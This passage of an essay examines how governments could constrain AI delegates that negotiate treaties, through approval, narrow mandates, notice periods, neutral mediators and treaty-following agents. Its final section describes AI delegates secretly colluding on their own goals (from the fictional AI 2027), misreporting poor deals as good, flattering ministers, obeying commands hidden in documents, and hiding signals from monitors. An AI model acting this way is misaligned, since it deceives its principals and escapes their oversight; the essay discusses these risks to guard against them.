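It also weakens the delegate's promises, mostly before approval. B has little reason to remove its pumps from the river while A's parliament might still reject the deal. Once A has ratified, its promise may be more credible than any its delegate could have made alone, because breaking it would embarrass everyone who voted for it. The need for approval can also strengthen a bargaining position, since Putnam's negotiator with a difficult parliament can credibly refuse to concede more.

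The harder problem is getting people to read what they approve. An official who handles 40 deals in an eight-hour day has at most 12 minutes for each. If the first few hundred are fine, the official will probably stop looking closely, and a bad deal is then likely to pass. Parliaments have a similar problem. In Britain the government must show most treaties to Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, but most go through without a vote.

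A ministry could limit the number of deals its delegate may submit, though this would give up some of the speed that made an AI attractive. It could also test its reviewers by occasionally slipping in a deal with a serious flaw, much as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images their screeners see. An official who approved such a deal would learn from the mistake without harming the country.

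### Narrowing the mandate

Governments could also restrict what a delegate may discuss, how much it may give away and how long its authority lasts. A delegate that can sign only small fishing agreements can't trade away a naval base, however badly it misjudges the talks. Such a delegate is also harder to threaten, as Schelling noted of narrow agendas.

The main drawback of limiting delegates to single issues is that states lose trades between issues. If one pair of delegates handles only the river and another only the bay, each pair may well split its issue evenly. Each state then gets 50 points instead of the 70 it could have had by swapping. A government could reduce this loss by letting a delegate explore broad packages, sign only narrow ones, and refer anything larger to a minister.

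A mandate could also allow promises and forbid threats. The two can look alike because both can be conditional, as in "we will leave the bay only if you remove your pumps." One workable test is whether carrying out the statement would leave the other side worse off than having no deal. If A stays in the bay, B keeps its 20 points, but a blockade leaves B with 5. Under this rule, A's delegate could make the statement about the bay but could not threaten a blockade.

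The rule would be hard to apply because states often disagree about what would happen without a deal, for instance when one threatens to end aid that it might have ended anyway. A would also give up threats that might deter an attack, unless its leaders kept the power to make them. And the rule would not stop the delegate from irrevocably demanding 85 points, because refusing any lower offer only leaves B with no deal. A government worried about clashing demands would need to forbid such commitments separately, while still allowing safe Pareto improvements.

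### Waiting periods and mutual notice

International law often requires a state to give notice before it changes its position. Under the United Nations convention, if a state withdraws a reservation (an exception it made when joining a treaty), the withdrawal takes effect for another state only when that state receives notice. If a treaty has no exit clause but a state is still allowed to leave, it must give at least 12 months' notice. A state can take back a formal notice of withdrawal before the notice takes effect.

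Two governments could apply the same idea to bargaining. Each delegate would have to announce a commitment several days before it took effect, and could withdraw it in the meantime. This would prevent collisions that happen because neither side knew what the other had done, but not deliberate ones. If A and B both announced demands for 60 of 100 points, each might leave its demand in place until just before it took effect, hoping the other would withdraw first.

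A stricter rule would automatically cancel both demands whenever they were incompatible and return the delegates to ordinary bargaining. In the earlier model, a state that demands 60 under this rule gets 60 if the other stays flexible, rather than the 50 it would get by staying flexible too. If the other also demands 60, both demands lapse and each state gets 50, rather than the 40 it would get by staying flexible. Both states therefore announce demands, which lapse, and each gets 50 points without conflict.

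That is much better than the result with a fixed fallback of 20 points, because cancelled demands lead back to a good bargain. Real states might not reach a good bargain so easily. If A sincerely thinks it deserves 67 units of gas and B thinks it deserves 50, they could announce demands, see them lapse and start again for months.

The rule would also have to cover commitments made elsewhere, because A's parliament could still pass a law fixing A's demand. B could agree to ignore any commitment that A had not announced through the proper channel, but B might find such a law hard to ignore once it existed.

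Waiting does more obvious harm in emergencies, when three days' notice could mean three more days of fighting. The states could let a promise to stop shooting take effect at once and delay only demands and threats. Even then, a state that received notice of a threat might use the time to strike first.

### A neutral AI between the delegates

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* combines several of these limits. In its design, each side tells its own AI delegate openly what it wants. The delegate asks about anything unclear, then negotiates through a neutral AI mediator, which can hear private information from both sides without passing it on. The delegate consults its principal about important points it can't confidently judge, and eventually brings back a proposal and explains what getting more would involve.

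Forethought describes related tools that could be used after a deal is made. An AI arbitrator could settle disputes about what the agreement requires, with appeals to people. An AI auditor could read one side's confidential records, answer questions both sides had agreed on, and have the data deleted. Between two states, such an auditor might confirm that A had stopped fishing in the bay without showing B where A's navy had been.

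The mediator would mostly help with secrecy. Forethought acknowledges that a mediator can't remove every reason to lie, for the reasons Myerson and Satterthwaite gave, but hopes it could make lying seldom worthwhile or hard to plan. A mediator could also make incompatible commitments less likely by telling both sides whether their planned demands were compatible before either committed.

Even this small service would leak information. Suppose A knows only that the least B has decided to accept would leave A between 50 and 100 points. If A can keep submitting trial demands and learning whether each is compatible with B's limit, it can halve that range each time, and six demands narrow it to less than one point. The mediator would have to limit the number of trial demands, or answer only after both sides had submitted demands they were prepared to stand by.

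Both states would also have to trust whoever built and ran the mediator, and they would have reason to be careful. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to governments around the world for decades while American and West German intelligence secretly owned it and could read much of the traffic. Even without such deception, if both delegates and the mediator run on the same company's model, all three may overlook the same bad clause.

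Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and that making an AI serve someone's deeper interests, not just please them in the moment, is an unsolved problem. It suggests starting with decisions such as office temperature. It expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses, though it thinks some of the most valuable uses may be in diplomacy. It also warns that private coordination could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

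### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

All of these limits apply while the states are negotiating. *Treaty-Following AI* deals with the period afterwards, and proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would break a particular treaty. It leaves out AI negotiators and focuses on agents that do other work for a state, such as military, economic or intelligence tasks.

Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty terms that its plan might break and work out their plausible readings. It would then estimate the chance that the plan would breach them, and refuse to go ahead if that chance exceeded a limit set in advance. To save computing power, it might do this in full only when something looked doubtful, much as people don't consult a lawyer before every decision.

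This could help with commitment problems. Suppose AI agents run A's fishing fleet, and B can verify that they will refuse to enter the bay after next year. B can then remove its pumps without relying on the goodwill of A's next government, and may need fewer inspectors to watch A's boats. Without such limits, agents that serve a state loyally but ignore the law might also break treaties without being ordered to, and other states would find it hard to believe that nobody had told them to. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people who delegated work to machines found ways to encourage cheating without asking for it openly, and machines complied with requests to cheat more often than people did.

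The simplest loophole is to give the forbidden job to someone else. If the treaty covers only the fisheries ministry's agents, A could send boats controlled by another department's agents. Covering every government agent would close that loophole, but private companies and human captains could still do the job. A could also show B one version of the software and run another, or write treaty terms loose enough to allow what it wants.

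Current models may also misread the law. Judges gave AI-written arguments average to superior marks in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest for law students, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying an unwritten rule of international law and then fail to apply it. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so B could not rely on it.

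These agents are useful because they are firm, but their firmness would also make a bad treaty harder to leave. At least both states would have agreed to the text first. The idea could also apply to negotiators, although the proposal does not develop this. A delegate that followed the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten force except in narrow circumstances, should refuse to threaten the blockade. It could still demand 85 points, because no treaty forbids excessive demands.

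### Delegates that serve themselves or each other

Most of these limits assume that the delegate is trying to serve its state. That assumption fails in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. The American and Chinese governments both rely on AIs that secretly have goals of their own. The AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which a new AI, designed by both of them, will make sure that each country keeps its word. The governments think the new AI is loyal to the treaty, but the two AIs have built it to pursue a compromise between their own aims, and people in both countries lose control.

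The story is an illustration and isn't evidence of how likely this is. Both AIs would have to be disloyal, find this out about each other and strike a bargain that nobody notices. But the story shows a weakness in human approval, because by the time people sign the treaty, they depend on the same AIs to tell them whether it is safe.

Disloyalty could also be much less dramatic. A company that rated its delegates by how many talks ended in agreement could produce one that signed poor deals and made them sound good. A delegate trained to please ministers might bring back a treaty that would look good at a press conference. Another state could hide a command in a document the delegate reads, and the delegate would then work for that state without any plan of its own.

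A government could ask an AI from another supplier, which has no contact with the other side, to look for the strongest reasons to reject each deal. The government could also keep every message between the delegates and require them to use language that people can read. These checks would make secret bargains harder, though two capable models might still hide signals in ordinary sentences. If the reviewing AI were less capable than the delegate it was checking, it might also miss a bad deal, much as people with the weaker agent did in Anthropic's market.
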